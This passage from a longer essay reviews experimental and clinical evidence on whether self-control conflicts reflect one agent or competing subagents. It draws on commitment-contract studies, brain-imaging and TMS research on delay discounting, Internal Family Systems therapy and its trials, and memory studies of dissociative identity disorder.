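Toussaert observed both whether people wanted to remove a temptation and what they did when it stayed. In the experiment, 120 people watched a number that changed every second, usually for 45 minutes. Five times, they were prompted for the latest number, and they earned 2 dollars for each correct answer. The temptation was the chance to read a strange true story by someone else in the room. Anyone who read it gave up the pay for one prompt.

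Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. Each participant then had at least a 50% chance of getting the free choice, whatever their ranking, so some people faced a temptation they had asked to avoid.

Forty-three people gave the most common ranking, with no access first, the free choice second and certain access last. Only one of them predicted that someone with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who then faced the free choice, one read it. This fits people who resist but find it hard much better than people who expect to give in some of the time. Someone certain to give in would rank no access first and the other two equally, and only three people gave that ranking.

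The task also provided some evidence that having the choice hurt performance. Among people with no access to the story, 52 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those given the choice. After Toussaert adjusted for differences in what the two groups had wanted, the gap was still about 19 percentage points but was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Some people only weakly preferred to have the story removed. Of the 43, 18 would not pay a cent or spend an extra minute on the task to have no access to the story instead of a free choice. When Toussaert counted only preferences that people would pay for, the group shrank to 28, or 23 per cent of participants.

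Some of the results also conflict with the single-agent account. Set Betweenness forbids ranking the free choice above both alternatives or below both, but in the original rankings 34 per cent of participants put it above and 7 per cent put it below. People who are unsure what they will want may have good reason to keep their options open, but explaining this requires a richer model. Overall, the experiment counts against the simplest version of Strotz's successive selves, at least for small temptations in a laboratory. It doesn't favour one agent over a planner with doers or a long-run self with short-run selves, because all three models predict the most common ranking.

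### Contracts to visit the gym less

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually look for self-control problems by offering commitment contracts, which restrict people's later options or penalise them for failing to do what they planned. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered such contracts to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between 80 dollars outright and 80 dollars only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option never pays more, but 49 per cent chose it. That share was 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

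The researchers also offered members 80 dollars on condition that they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, though few people need help to stay away from a gym. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. They found that neither confusion between the two kinds of contract nor inattention explained the result, and they conclude that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth.

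Carrera and colleagues also told some members about their past visits and warned them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made members more aware of their problem but less willing to sign a contract to visit more, perhaps because they now expected to miss the target and lose the 80 dollars. Low demand for contracts is therefore poor evidence that people have no conflict with their later selves.

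A better measure is how much people will pay for an incentive. Someone who expects to visit 8 times, and is content with that, should value an extra dollar per visit at about 8 dollars. On average, members valued such increases more highly, which implies that they would pay between 1.78 and 3.00 dollars for each extra visit by their future selves. From these valuations and actual attendance, Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Members therefore seem to have had self-control problems that they partly recognised, but the size of those problems was unrelated to who signed the contracts.

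Signing a commitment contract also leaves many people worse off. Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who took the contracts to visit more lost the equivalent of 8 to 19 dollars on average. *When Commitment Fails* reports another experiment, in which people with low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Fifty-five per cent defaulted and lost money.

The Philippine account had no such penalty, so customers who opened it by mistake risked less. Women whose preferences reversed with time were also more likely to open it, but nothing comparable predicted who signed the gym contracts. However, the bank did not offer an account designed to make people save less, so nobody knows how many of the 202 savers would have opened that one too.

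## Brain scans of people choosing between money now and money later

A planner with doers, a long-run self with short-run selves, and one agent who finds self-control hard would all open the same locked account. Brain scans might distinguish these models by showing whether patient and impatient motives depend on different parts of the brain. Most researchers who have looked for this use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks oxygen in the blood and so shows roughly where brain cells are more active.

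In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller reward and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the rewards were gift certificates worth 5 to 40 dollars. The earliest were available on the day of the scan and the latest after six weeks, and each person received one of the rewards they had chosen.

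Some regions were more active when one of the two rewards was available that day, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline. Other regions were equally active whatever the delay. To exclude those that only handled vision and movement, McClure's team kept only regions that were more active when the choice was difficult. These were parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the forehead, and of the parietal cortex further back. This second set was more active than the first when people turned down money that day for a larger sum later, and about as active as the first when they took the money that day.

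McClure's team concluded that people have an impatient system, which responds mainly to immediate rewards, and a patient one, which weighs rewards at any delay. They linked the two systems to β and δ in Laibson's model. The saver with a β of 0.4 valued 50 euros today at 50 and 100 euros in three days at 40. Multiplying both values by 2.5 gives 125 and 100, which we can split between two systems. The patient system values the rewards at 50 and 100, and the impatient system adds 75 to the value of the 50 euros because they are available today. The choices are the same with or without this split, so the case for two systems depends on the scans.

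### One value or two

Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, objected that a region tracking a single value would produce the same scans. To someone who discounts hyperbolically with k at 0.05 per day, 20 dollars is worth 20 dollars if received today, 11.8 if received in two weeks and 8 if received in 30 days. A region that tracked this value would be much more active for money today, even if it had no special role in impatience. McClure's team had tried to rule this out by controlling for value, but they assumed that everyone discounted at a constant 7.5 per cent a week, which misses the steep early fall.

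A better test is to measure how fast delay lowers each person's valuations and check whether activity in the supposedly impatient regions falls faster than those valuations do. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher did this with ten people in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). Each person made 576 to 720 choices between 20 dollars immediately and a larger sum after six hours to six months. The experimenters paid the money onto a debit card on the promised date, so waiting involved no extra trouble. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to each person's choices, and the least patient person's discount rate was more than ten times the most patient person's.

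In the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, activity rose and fell with the value that each person's choices implied, for both immediate and delayed rewards. Glimcher and colleagues found no sign that longer delays reduced activity in any of these regions faster or more slowly than they reduced the person's valuations. If the regions belonged to an impatient system that was only one of two influences on choice, their activity should have fallen faster than those valuations.

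This is strong evidence against treating those regions as an impatient subagent, although it comes from only ten people. It is weaker evidence against coalitions in general, because the diner who weighted taste and health also had one total for each dish, and a brain region that tracked those totals would show a single value. Research on dieters suggests that the brain may combine considerations in this way. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system*, found that activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in dieters who controlled themselves, but only taste in those who didn't.

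Gul and Pesendorfer model a person as a single agent who is made worse off by temptation. They argue that no discovery about how the brain works can refute a theory about choices. Glimcher and colleagues accept this but think it unwise to ignore anything that might help explain choices.

### Sixty days later

If an impatient system responds only to immediate rewards, people should discount at a steadier rate when neither reward is immediate. Glimcher and colleagues tested this in a new group by adding 60 days to both payments in some choices. Each person's discounting was as steep and as hyperbolic from day 60 as from today. The value regions were less active overall but still tracked value. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (2010), Kable and Glimcher proposed that people discount from the soonest reward on offer.

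This result is a problem for both sides. Someone who discounts from the soonest reward makes the same choice between $20 now and $30 in a month as between $20 in 60 days and $30 in 90 days. Their preference never reverses as the rewards come closer, while an ordinary hyperbolic discounter's would. But Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, found that their 24 participants chose the smaller reward more often when it was immediate than when both rewards came with an extra delay.

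Newer results also supported McClure's side. In *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) had thirsty people choose between small amounts of juice or water over delays of minutes, and again found two patterns of activity. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. On the curve above, 20 dollars is worth 13.3 dollars now if delayed by 10 days and 3.3 if delayed by 100, so activity in a region that tracked value should have differed. But participants may have ignored the length of the delays because they didn't have to choose.

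Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, compared immediate and delayed rewards that people found equally attractive when choosing between them. When people weren't making that choice, the immediate rewards motivated them more. This fits Ainslie's theory that people bargain with their future selves, since following a personal rule could lead someone to choose more patiently than their attraction to the rewards alone would. It also shows that a value inferred from choices may leave out some of what motivates a person.

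Pooling many scans has not settled the dispute. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a meta-analysis, found that the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex were more active when people chose the sooner reward, as McClure's team would expect. But largely the same regions tracked subjective value, as Kable and Glimcher would expect. No region was consistently more active when people chose the later reward. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, adolescents had more activity in part of the ventral striatum when they chose to wait, which is hard to explain if that region always promotes choosing the sooner reward.

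### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

Scans show which regions are active during a choice but not whether the choice depends on them. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex often give more weight to immediate rewards and plan poorly, but their injuries can affect many abilities at once. Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010), in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, instead used magnetic pulses to disrupt the region temporarily. Disrupting the left side, but not the right, made people choose immediate rewards more often. Disrupting either side had no effect on choices between two delayed rewards, such as 20 dollars in two weeks or 30 in four, an example from Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*. People's ratings of how much the rewards were worth did not change either.

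This is the best evidence that a separate process helps people resist immediate rewards, because their choices changed while their valuations stayed the same. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (Hare, Hakimi and Rangel, 2014) suggests instead that the left lateral prefrontal cortex changes the values themselves. The researchers scanned 27 people who chose between 25 dollars that day and up to 54 dollars later. The left lateral region was more active when people waited, even after controlling for how much each person valued the delayed reward. Its influence on the medial value region also seemed to increase. The researchers could predict with 71 per cent accuracy whether someone discounted more steeply than average, using activity in the two regions and the connections between them.

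The two findings are compatible if the lateral region affects values only while a person is choosing. But the value signal was less clear in this study than in Kable and Glimcher's. Activity in the medial region rose with the value of the delayed reward in some people and fell in others. The researchers found a consistent signal only by assuming that people measure value relative to the option they usually choose, an explanation they adopted after seeing the data.

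The lateral prefrontal cortex does not always favour restraint, either. *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* (Hutcherson and Tusche, 2022) cites an experiment in which disrupting this region made people more generous when they divided money with a stranger. Patience also depends on other regions. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* describes disrupting an area towards the back of the brain and concludes that the area helps people wait by focusing their attention on the future.

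### The course of a decision

On the override model, an impulse arises and self-control then stops it. The Conversation's *Devil versus angel* compares this to an angel who arrives late and must defeat a devil. In the main alternative, a single process gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. In a choice between a sundae and an apple, taste and health both contribute evidence, weighted by how much the person cares about each at that moment.

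A single decision process can look like one process overriding another if one kind of evidence arrives later. Suppose taste moves the balance towards the sundae by 4 points every tenth of a second, while health moves it towards the apple by 6 points but starts 0.2 seconds later. The sundae leads by 8 points when health starts to count, and the apple then gains 2 points every tenth of a second. Someone who decides as soon as either option leads by 7 points has already chosen the sundae, while someone who waits for a lead of 10 chooses the apple 1.1 seconds after the start. The second person's hand might start towards the sundae and turn back, although nothing has overridden the process that started the movement.

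Researchers study how such decisions unfold by recording the path of a computer mouse as people choose. *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)* explains that the area between this path and a straight line measures how strongly the rejected option attracted the person. In *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness* (2014), Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues found that taste began to affect the choice about 195 milliseconds before health did. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports a similar gap: taste affected the mouse's path after 899 milliseconds on average, and health after 1,044. Sullivan has suggested that a short wait before choosing might give health information time to affect the choice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Processing Speed Helps Determine Whether We Choose Carrots Over Chocolates*.

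If people resist temptation by overriding an impulse late in the choice, their computer mouse should turn abruptly. The psychologists Paul Stillman and Melissa Ferguson looked for such turns in four studies and found that people who resisted temptation usually moved the mouse smoothly. People with better self-control also showed less conflict in their movements. These results count against a late override, but not against two subagents that influence the hand throughout the choice, since their combined influence could produce a smooth curve.

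Response times help too. In *Developmental Changes*, people controlled themselves in about a third of their choices, and took 0.14 seconds longer when they did. Both models can explain this, because an override takes time and so does choosing against one's stronger preference. But Hare and colleagues could compare people who usually waited for the money with people who usually took it at once:

| People | Time when choosing to wait | Time when taking the money that day |
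|---|---|---|
| Those who usually waited | 1.13 seconds | 1.28 seconds |
| Those who usually took the money that day | 1.28 seconds | 1.14 seconds |

Each group was faster when it made its usual choice, as a single-process model predicts. If waiting always required overriding an impulse, both groups should have been slower when they chose to wait. A defender of the override model could answer that practice makes self-control quick.

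Hutcherson and Tusche devised a way to compare the two models using brain scans. In their model, activity increases with the amount of evidence and the time a decision takes. Choosing healthy food should therefore produce more activity than choosing unhealthy food when a person cares mostly about taste, but not when they care at least as much about health. Under the override model, deliberately focusing on health should increase lateral prefrontal activity during healthy choices.

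In one experiment, more than 100 people chose foods. When they chose as they liked, taste counted about twelve times as much as health, and healthy choices came with more lateral prefrontal activity than unhealthy ones. When the experimenters told them to focus on health, health counted about one and a half times as much as taste, and the difference in activity disappeared. In another experiment, 49 people divided money with a stranger. Generous choices came with more activity there than selfish ones, but not when people focused on ethics or on the other person's feelings.

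Both results favour a single process, though Hutcherson and Tusche note that the region might do some other job that takes longer when a decision is hard. Evidence from daily life also fits a single process. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, describes research in which people with high self-control reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, but were not necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment.

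### Habits and plans

The best-developed case for more than one controller in the brain comes from research on learning. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food usually presses less if the food later makes it ill, but after long training it may keep pressing. If one part of the striatum is damaged, even a rat with long training presses less once the food has made it ill. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect, so that even a briefly trained rat keeps pressing.

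In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained these results with two controllers. The habit controller stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward. The planning controller calculates each action's value when needed, using a map of what the action leads to. Suppose a pellet's value to the rat drops from 10 to 0. The planning controller's value for pressing drops to 0 at once. If the habit controller closes a fifth of the gap after each pellet, its value falls only to 8 after one pellet and 6.4 after two. In the model, the controller with the more certain estimate determines what the rat does.

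Daw and other colleagues published a test for people in 2011, known as the two-step task. A person picks one of two symbols. The first leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the second does the reverse. On the new screen the person picks again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly. What they do in the next round depends on how they learn:

| Last round | Habit-like learner's next first choice | Planner's next first choice |
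|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Unusual screen, won | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Usual screen, lost | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, lost | Other symbol | Same symbol |

After a win on the unusual screen, the planner switches because the other symbol is more likely to lead back there. The 17 people in the experiment showed a mixture of the two patterns. Signals in the ventral striatum also reflected a mixture, although many researchers had linked that region to habit-like learning. The two ways of learning therefore seem less separate in the human brain than the rat studies suggested.

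In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the two-step task can look like a mixture of habit and planning. When they used a story to explain the reasons for the rules, people behaved almost entirely as planners. A mixed score in the task is therefore not enough to show that two controllers guide a person's choices, though the rat experiments remain good evidence that different brain circuits support habits and plans.

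### What would make a brain system a subagent

To count as a thick subagent, a brain system would need its own values, its own predictions, and actions aimed at the other system, all of which Schelling's alarm-setter has.

Nobody has clearly shown that two brain systems in a healthy person have separate values. Kable and Glimcher tested for this by looking for regions whose activity falls with delay at different rates, and found none. Taste and health influence choices at different times, but a single agent could weigh both. The habit-like and planning-based controllers both pursue reward. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting on an outdated estimate of what pressing is worth, not on a rival goal.

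The evidence for separate predictions is better. The two controllers can predict different results from the same action, and in rats one can keep working after the other is damaged. Split-brain patients' hemispheres also use different information, but only after surgery.

The left prefrontal cortex may influence the value region, but parts of any machine influence one another. This influence would be an action aimed at the value region only if the prefrontal cortex predicted what that region would do and acted to change it. Locking money away in advance looks more like such an action. In 2013, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active when people gave up access to a tempting reward in advance. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues later found that electrical stimulation there made people more willing to limit their later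 choices in this way. These results link foresight about temptation to a particular region, but a single agent who expects self-control to be difficult would use the same foresight.

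## Therapy that treats a person as a set of parts

Nobody has clearly shown that a healthy brain contains systems with separate values, but many therapists talk to their clients as if it did. In Internal Family Systems therapy (IFS), a client asks an inner "part" what it fears and what it is trying to achieve, and may then bargain with it. More than 12,000 clinicians had trained in IFS by 2022, according to *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*. The paper describes each part as a sub-personality with its own motives, thoughts and perceptions, which makes it a thick subagent.

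In *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, Kseib (2021) interviewed Richard Schwartz, the founder of Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy, who thinks that people are born with their parts and that trauma forces some of them into harmful roles. Parts called exiles hold painful memories of events the person couldn't handle, such as a humiliating rejection. Managers try to keep those memories from surfacing, for example by stopping the person from ever asking anyone out. Firefighters act once the pain has surfaced, for example by making the person drink. IFS also holds that everyone has a Self, a calm, curious and compassionate core that is distinct from the parts.

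*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) divides the treatment into two phases. In "unblending", the client picks a passing thought, feeling or bodily sensation and notices their own attitude to it. If a client hates the part that makes them drink, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and addresses it first. They continue until the client feels only curiosity and compassion, which IFS takes as a sign that the Self is present. In "unburdening", the client revisits a painful memory in imagination and gives the exile the support that was missing at the time. The managers and firefighters should then have less to guard against.

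### A robot that is afraid of the stove

The writer Kaj Sotala twice dismissed Internal Family Systems (IFS) as nonsense before trying it. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala (2019) argues that ordinary learning could produce something like the managers, firefighters and exiles that IFS describes. The essay, part of the LessWrong series "Multiagent Models of Mind", relies on global workspace theory, which holds that the contents of consciousness occupy a small workspace in the brain that many other brain systems can read.

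Sotala illustrates the idea with an imaginary robot. Its subagents propose fears, thoughts and intentions for the workspace, and at each moment a lottery picks one, with chances proportional to the votes behind it. The robot acts on an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several moments in a row. Suppose the robot burns its hand on a stove:

1. Pain sensors register the damage, and the robot permanently stores a memory of the burn and the moments before it. This memory is the exile.
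2. A fear model learns from the memory and sends fear to the workspace whenever the robot sees or imagines something similar.
3. A manager learns which situations set off the fear, and votes for anything that keeps the robot out of them. It may even block thoughts about cooking.
4. One morning the robot approaches the stove to make breakfast anyway. The fear starts, and a firefighter votes for a distraction that has worked before, such as looking at pictures.
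5. The pictures absorb the robot until a second fear, of failing to make breakfast, sends it back to the stove. There the first fear returns.

Suppose that in this lottery a planning subagent casts 2 votes for cooking, the fear of the stove casts 6 for leaving, and an intention must win three draws in a row. The chance of winning the next three draws is (2/8)³, or 1.6 per cent, for cooking and (6/8)³, or 42 per cent, for leaving. If the fear of failure adds 10 votes for cooking, cooking's chance rises to 30 per cent and leaving's falls to 4 per cent.

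On this model, a failure of will is an unresolved contest between subagents. The robot itself wouldn't know this, because the subagent that explains its behaviour sees intentions and actions but not which subagents voted for them. That subagent might conclude that the robot is forgetful. An observer couldn't be sure either, because if a single draw settled each action and the votes never changed, the robot's choices would fit the Luce model of a single noisy chooser.

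Sotala's managers resemble Schelling's alarm-setter, but they see only what reaches the workspace and can't see or talk to the other subagents. They can still form alliances by trial and error. If a curious subagent keeps proposing to touch the hot stove, a manager may learn to vote for cooking dinner because that crowds out the proposal.

Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, makes the more modest claim that parts are clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, rather than "full-blown subminds". One IFS book describes a client with a "confuser" part that distracts them from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala thinks the client probably happened to become confused once while uncomfortable, the confusion brought relief, and the brain learned to repeat it, without any agent in the client's head setting out to confuse them. If this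 happened at age six, the brain may have stored other feelings from that age with it, so the client may feel that they are talking to a child.

Sotala also makes the Self less mysterious by suggesting that it is a state of the mind rather than another agent. On this view, a mind is in that state when no subagent has an unusually large share of the votes.

### Why competing parts usually get along

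Most people hold down jobs and bring up children, so a model of competing subagents has to explain why behaviour is usually coherent. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, calls behaviour coherent if people switch to a better way of reaching their goals once they know of one. People often do switch, for instance when someone points out a quicker order for their chores.

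A part's vote carries more weight when it concerns something important, such as immediate danger, so the result resembles a calculation of expected utility. People can also reconsider old memories, which can let a protective part relax once the danger has passed. When one protective part causes new problems, the mind may add another to deal with them.

Sotala's example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protective part of him agrees to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second part makes him avoid people who might ask him for things. Some still ask, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Together, the parts protect Eric from having to refuse anyone, but they also do him a lot of harm.

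On this view, bad habits persist because only some subagents are convinced that a change would help. Someone may believe they have better ideas when they let their mind wander, yet still check their phone whenever they are bored. Checking it has been rewarding many times, while the benefits of boredom are uncertain. Sotala concludes that the mind as a whole doesn't yet know that the change would be an improvement.

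That conclusion is hard to test, because anything a person does can be interpreted as the decision of the whole mind. The model does predict that people will drop a habit fastest when the benefit is quick and obvious, and will return to old habits under stress. But a single agent that learned from experience and trusted familiar responses in a crisis would do the same.

### Masks and epicycles

Gordon Seidoh Worley, another LessWrong writer, proposed an opposing account in 2017. Worley had long felt like a rider struggling to steer an elephant, but came to see the psyche as one optimisation process with inconsistent preferences. Worley compared it to a box of gears, each representing a preference, which sometimes turn together and sometimes grind.

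On this account, a subagent is a mask. Some masked actors play their character so completely that they forget themselves. Similarly, someone who speaks as "Ambition" or "Lazy" brings out preferences that their other desires usually drown out. Worley compares subagents to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to predict the planets' movements. Epicycles are convenient and give correct predictions, but nothing in the sky corresponds to them.

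Worley's account has no inner people, but it doesn't make the person a single agent in the economist's sense either, because no single utility function fits inconsistent preferences. It also predicts little unless someone can say which gears will turn and when. Worley admits that the theory is probably too complicated to help most people.

pjeby, who had argued against utility functions in the 2010 exchange, complained that dividing a person into many smaller people explains nothing. Learned rules could do the same work as managers and firefighters. Eric's first protective part, for example, could simply be the rule "when someone asks for something, say yes". Sotala answered that the model's subagents are not small people but simple learners, each trying to achieve or prevent something. Another commenter on LessWrong accepted that the brain has separate components but doubted that they are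 much like agents, and thought the idea appealed more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists.

Calling a part a "subagent" is justified only if the part pursues a goal flexibly. A learner with a goal should find another method when its usual one stops working, as happens in Eric's story, whereas a fixed rule should keep producing the same response. But this flexibility wouldn't show that Eric has several agents inside him, because a single agent afraid of refusing people could find the same three solutions.

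### What the trials found

Trials of IFS have been small, and most had no comparison group. Most of the patients had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

| Patients | Treatment | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 with rheumatoid arthritis (2013) | IFS groups for nine months | Information by post | Less joint pain and depression, still present a year later |
| 17 with PTSD after childhood trauma (2021) | 16 individual sessions | None | Large fall in PTSD symptoms |
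| 10 with PTSD and substance use disorder (2025) | 12 group and 6 individual sessions | None | Symptoms fell by 1.7 points a week on an 80-point scale |
| 60 with PTSD (January 2026) | 16 group and 8 individual sessions | Nature-based stress reduction | Both groups improved, with no significant difference |
| 30 with PTSD (November 2026) | 16 group and 6 to 8 individual sessions | None | Symptoms fell by about 9 points on the same scale |

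Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how many patients would have improved anyway. The arthritis trial had one, but its members received only information by post, so the therapy group's regular company and attention could explain the difference.

The most informative trial, reported in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 30 patients to IFS and 30 to a programme about nature with the same number of sessions. The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2021) republished, describes the nature programme as an "attention placebo" and specifies that the interviewers who measured symptoms should not know which treatment a patient had received. The IFS patients attended more group sessions and were more satisfied, but their symptoms did not improve significantly more. A trial of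 this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so IFS could still have a modest advantage. According to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's non-profit partner paid for the trial, but the researchers worked independently.

Clinicians writing for the Society for Psychotherapy argue that IFS is used more widely than the evidence supports. They note that existing studies excluded people with psychosis, and worry that therapists may be using IFS with such patients anyway.

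A therapy can work even if its picture of the mind is wrong. The patients in the nature programme improved without learning to talk to parts, so attention, a supportive group or time may have helped both sets of patients. IFS may also teach useful skills that don't depend on parts. In the November study, Ally and colleagues found that patients who became kinder to themselves and better at viewing their thoughts from a distance tended to have larger falls in PTSD symptoms. They measured all these changes over the same period, so they can't tell which caused which. Mindfulness training aims to build the same two skills without assuming that anyone has parts.

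Imagining parts could help people even if the parts don't exist. Sotala suggests that when someone comforts a lonely "six-year-old" inside them, they add an experience of being cared for to a memory of being neglected, and so change what they learned from it. Researchers could test whether imagining parts helps by comparing IFS with the same exercises without any mention of parts, but a better result for IFS wouldn't show that the parts exist.

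### Discovering parts or inventing them

Clients' reports might seem to be direct evidence of parts. In a review of a book about IFS, Scott Alexander wrote that clients are supposed to discover their parts, not make them up. A client looking for what is ruining their relationships might meet a snake called Sabby, who says she is protecting them from heartbreak.

Some therapists objected, and Alexander published their replies in *What Is Going On In IFS?*. One had never put clients into a trance for IFS and warned that doing so could make them more suggestible. Another compared IFS to a mixture of attending to bodily feelings and role-playing. The second therapist knew a man who visited some of his parts every day, as if they were neighbours. The man's friend felt more like a ball of clay, pinching off parts when he needed them and rolling them back in afterwards.

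The second therapist also suggested why people's experiences differ. When asked about the part that makes them procrastinate, one person sees a fully formed imp. Another notices themselves thinking that procrastination is sneaky, looking for a sneaky image and settling on an imp. The first person may have gone through the same process without being aware of it. When Alexander tried to answer without inventing anything, he usually got random syllables, whatever he had last been thinking about, or a tiger.

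Introspection is therefore good evidence that people have conflicting wishes, but poor evidence of how many parts they have or whether those parts are agents. Feeling like one person proves little either. Schwartz himself holds that people whose parts cooperate mostly feel that way, and in Sotala's robot, the subagent that explains the robot's behaviour would describe a single self as long as the robot's actions made sense together.

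### One identity tested on another's memories

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, report two or more identities and large gaps in memory. One identity may say it knows nothing about what happened to another. If that were true, these identities would be the strongest clinical candidates for separate agents, because each would act on its own beliefs.

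Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested this with questions about patients' lives, such as their best friends and favourite food. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported no memory of it, and both identities answered the questions. Two weeks later, the identity that reported amnesia memorised three unrelated words. It was then shown a series of words and had 0.8 seconds to press "yes" for each memorised word and "no" for any other. The other words included its own answers, the other identity's answers and irrelevant words. People are usually slower to reject a word that means something to them.

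The table gives the average response times of nine patients, 27 healthy women, and 23 amateur actors who imitated the disorder and tried to hide what they recognised. The healthy women had no second identity, so they saw more irrelevant words instead.

| Group | Irrelevant words | Other identity's answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 462 ms | 487 ms | 491 ms |
| Healthy women | 449 ms | 452 ms | 480 ms |
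| Actors | 471 ms | 497 ms | 525 ms |

The patients were significantly slower to reject the other identity's answers than irrelevant words, and about as slow as they were to reject their own answers. Huntjens and colleagues conclude that the memories had passed between identities without the patients realising it. With only nine patients, the evidence is fragile. Even the delay for the patients' own answers, which should have been the clearest effect, was not statistically significant in this group.

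A defender of separate identities could reply that the patients recognised the words only unconsciously, which many definitions of amnesia allow. Huntjens and colleagues answer that the words should then have felt somewhat familiar, yet the patients did not rate them as significantly more relevant to themselves than irrelevant words. But on a scale up to 9, the average rating was 3.7 for these words and 2.6 for the irrelevant ones, and a study of nine people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

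In *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021) tested conscious memory more directly. Twelve patients heard one story in one identity and a second story in another. About 45 minutes later, the first identity had to recall both stories and then pick out sentences from them. Fourteen actors did the same while pretending to have the disorder. Another 21 people heard only one story, and 20 heard both.

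| Group | Second story: recalled | Second story: sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8% | 35% |
| Actors | 0% | 1% |
| People who heard one story | 0% | 2% |
| People who heard both stories | 56% | 88% |

The patients recognised about a third of the sentences that only their other identity had heard, and they almost never picked sentences that were in neither story. This is good evidence against completely separate memories. But they recognised 67 per cent of the sentences from the first identity's story, so the two identities did not have equal access to everything. The second story may have been harder to retrieve while in the first identity, or patients who were sure they had never heard it may have been reluctant to say they recognised its sentences.

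Like the split-brain experiments, both of these test beliefs rather than preferences, since neither offered both identities the same choices.

### Faking and suggestion

The actors in Marsh's experiment said they recognised almost nothing from the second story, as we would expect from people faking amnesia. The patients did not, which makes deliberate faking less likely. But the comparison doesn't show how the patients came to believe they had amnesia.

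The psychologist Nicholas Spanos argued in 1994 that people learn from therapists' questions, films, books and other people's expectations to see themselves as several identities. They may sincerely believe it, so they need not be faking. This would explain why patients report amnesia yet recognise what they say they have forgotten. The patients in the 2012 experiment had been in treatment for the disorder for almost nine years on average, which would have been long enough to learn the role.

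David Gleaves, another psychologist, replied in 1996 that Spanos had misunderstood how clinicians diagnose and treat the disorder, and defended the view that childhood trauma causes it. In 2012 Simone Reinders and colleagues compared patients with people who simulated two identities, including some who were especially prone to fantasy. The patients' brain activity and bodily reactions differed between identities in ways the simulators did not reproduce. This counts against the idea that patients are merely playing a part for the experimenter. It is weaker evidence against Spanos, because simulators who practice briefly can't reproduce what someone might learn over years of believing they have several identities.

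Trauma could also cause the distress while suggestion leads people to understand it as the work of separate identities. The memory experiments can't distinguish these explanations, since a mistaken belief in amnesia could arise under any of them. Researchers would learn more by following people with dissociative symptoms, starting before anyone suggests that they have more than one identity.

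## A drinker who wants to stop: whose preference the drinking reveals

Few people report a second identity, but many say they want to stop drinking and then drink. If choices reveal preferences, these people prefer to drink. But if a person is a coalition of subagents, one may prefer to drink while another prefers to stop.

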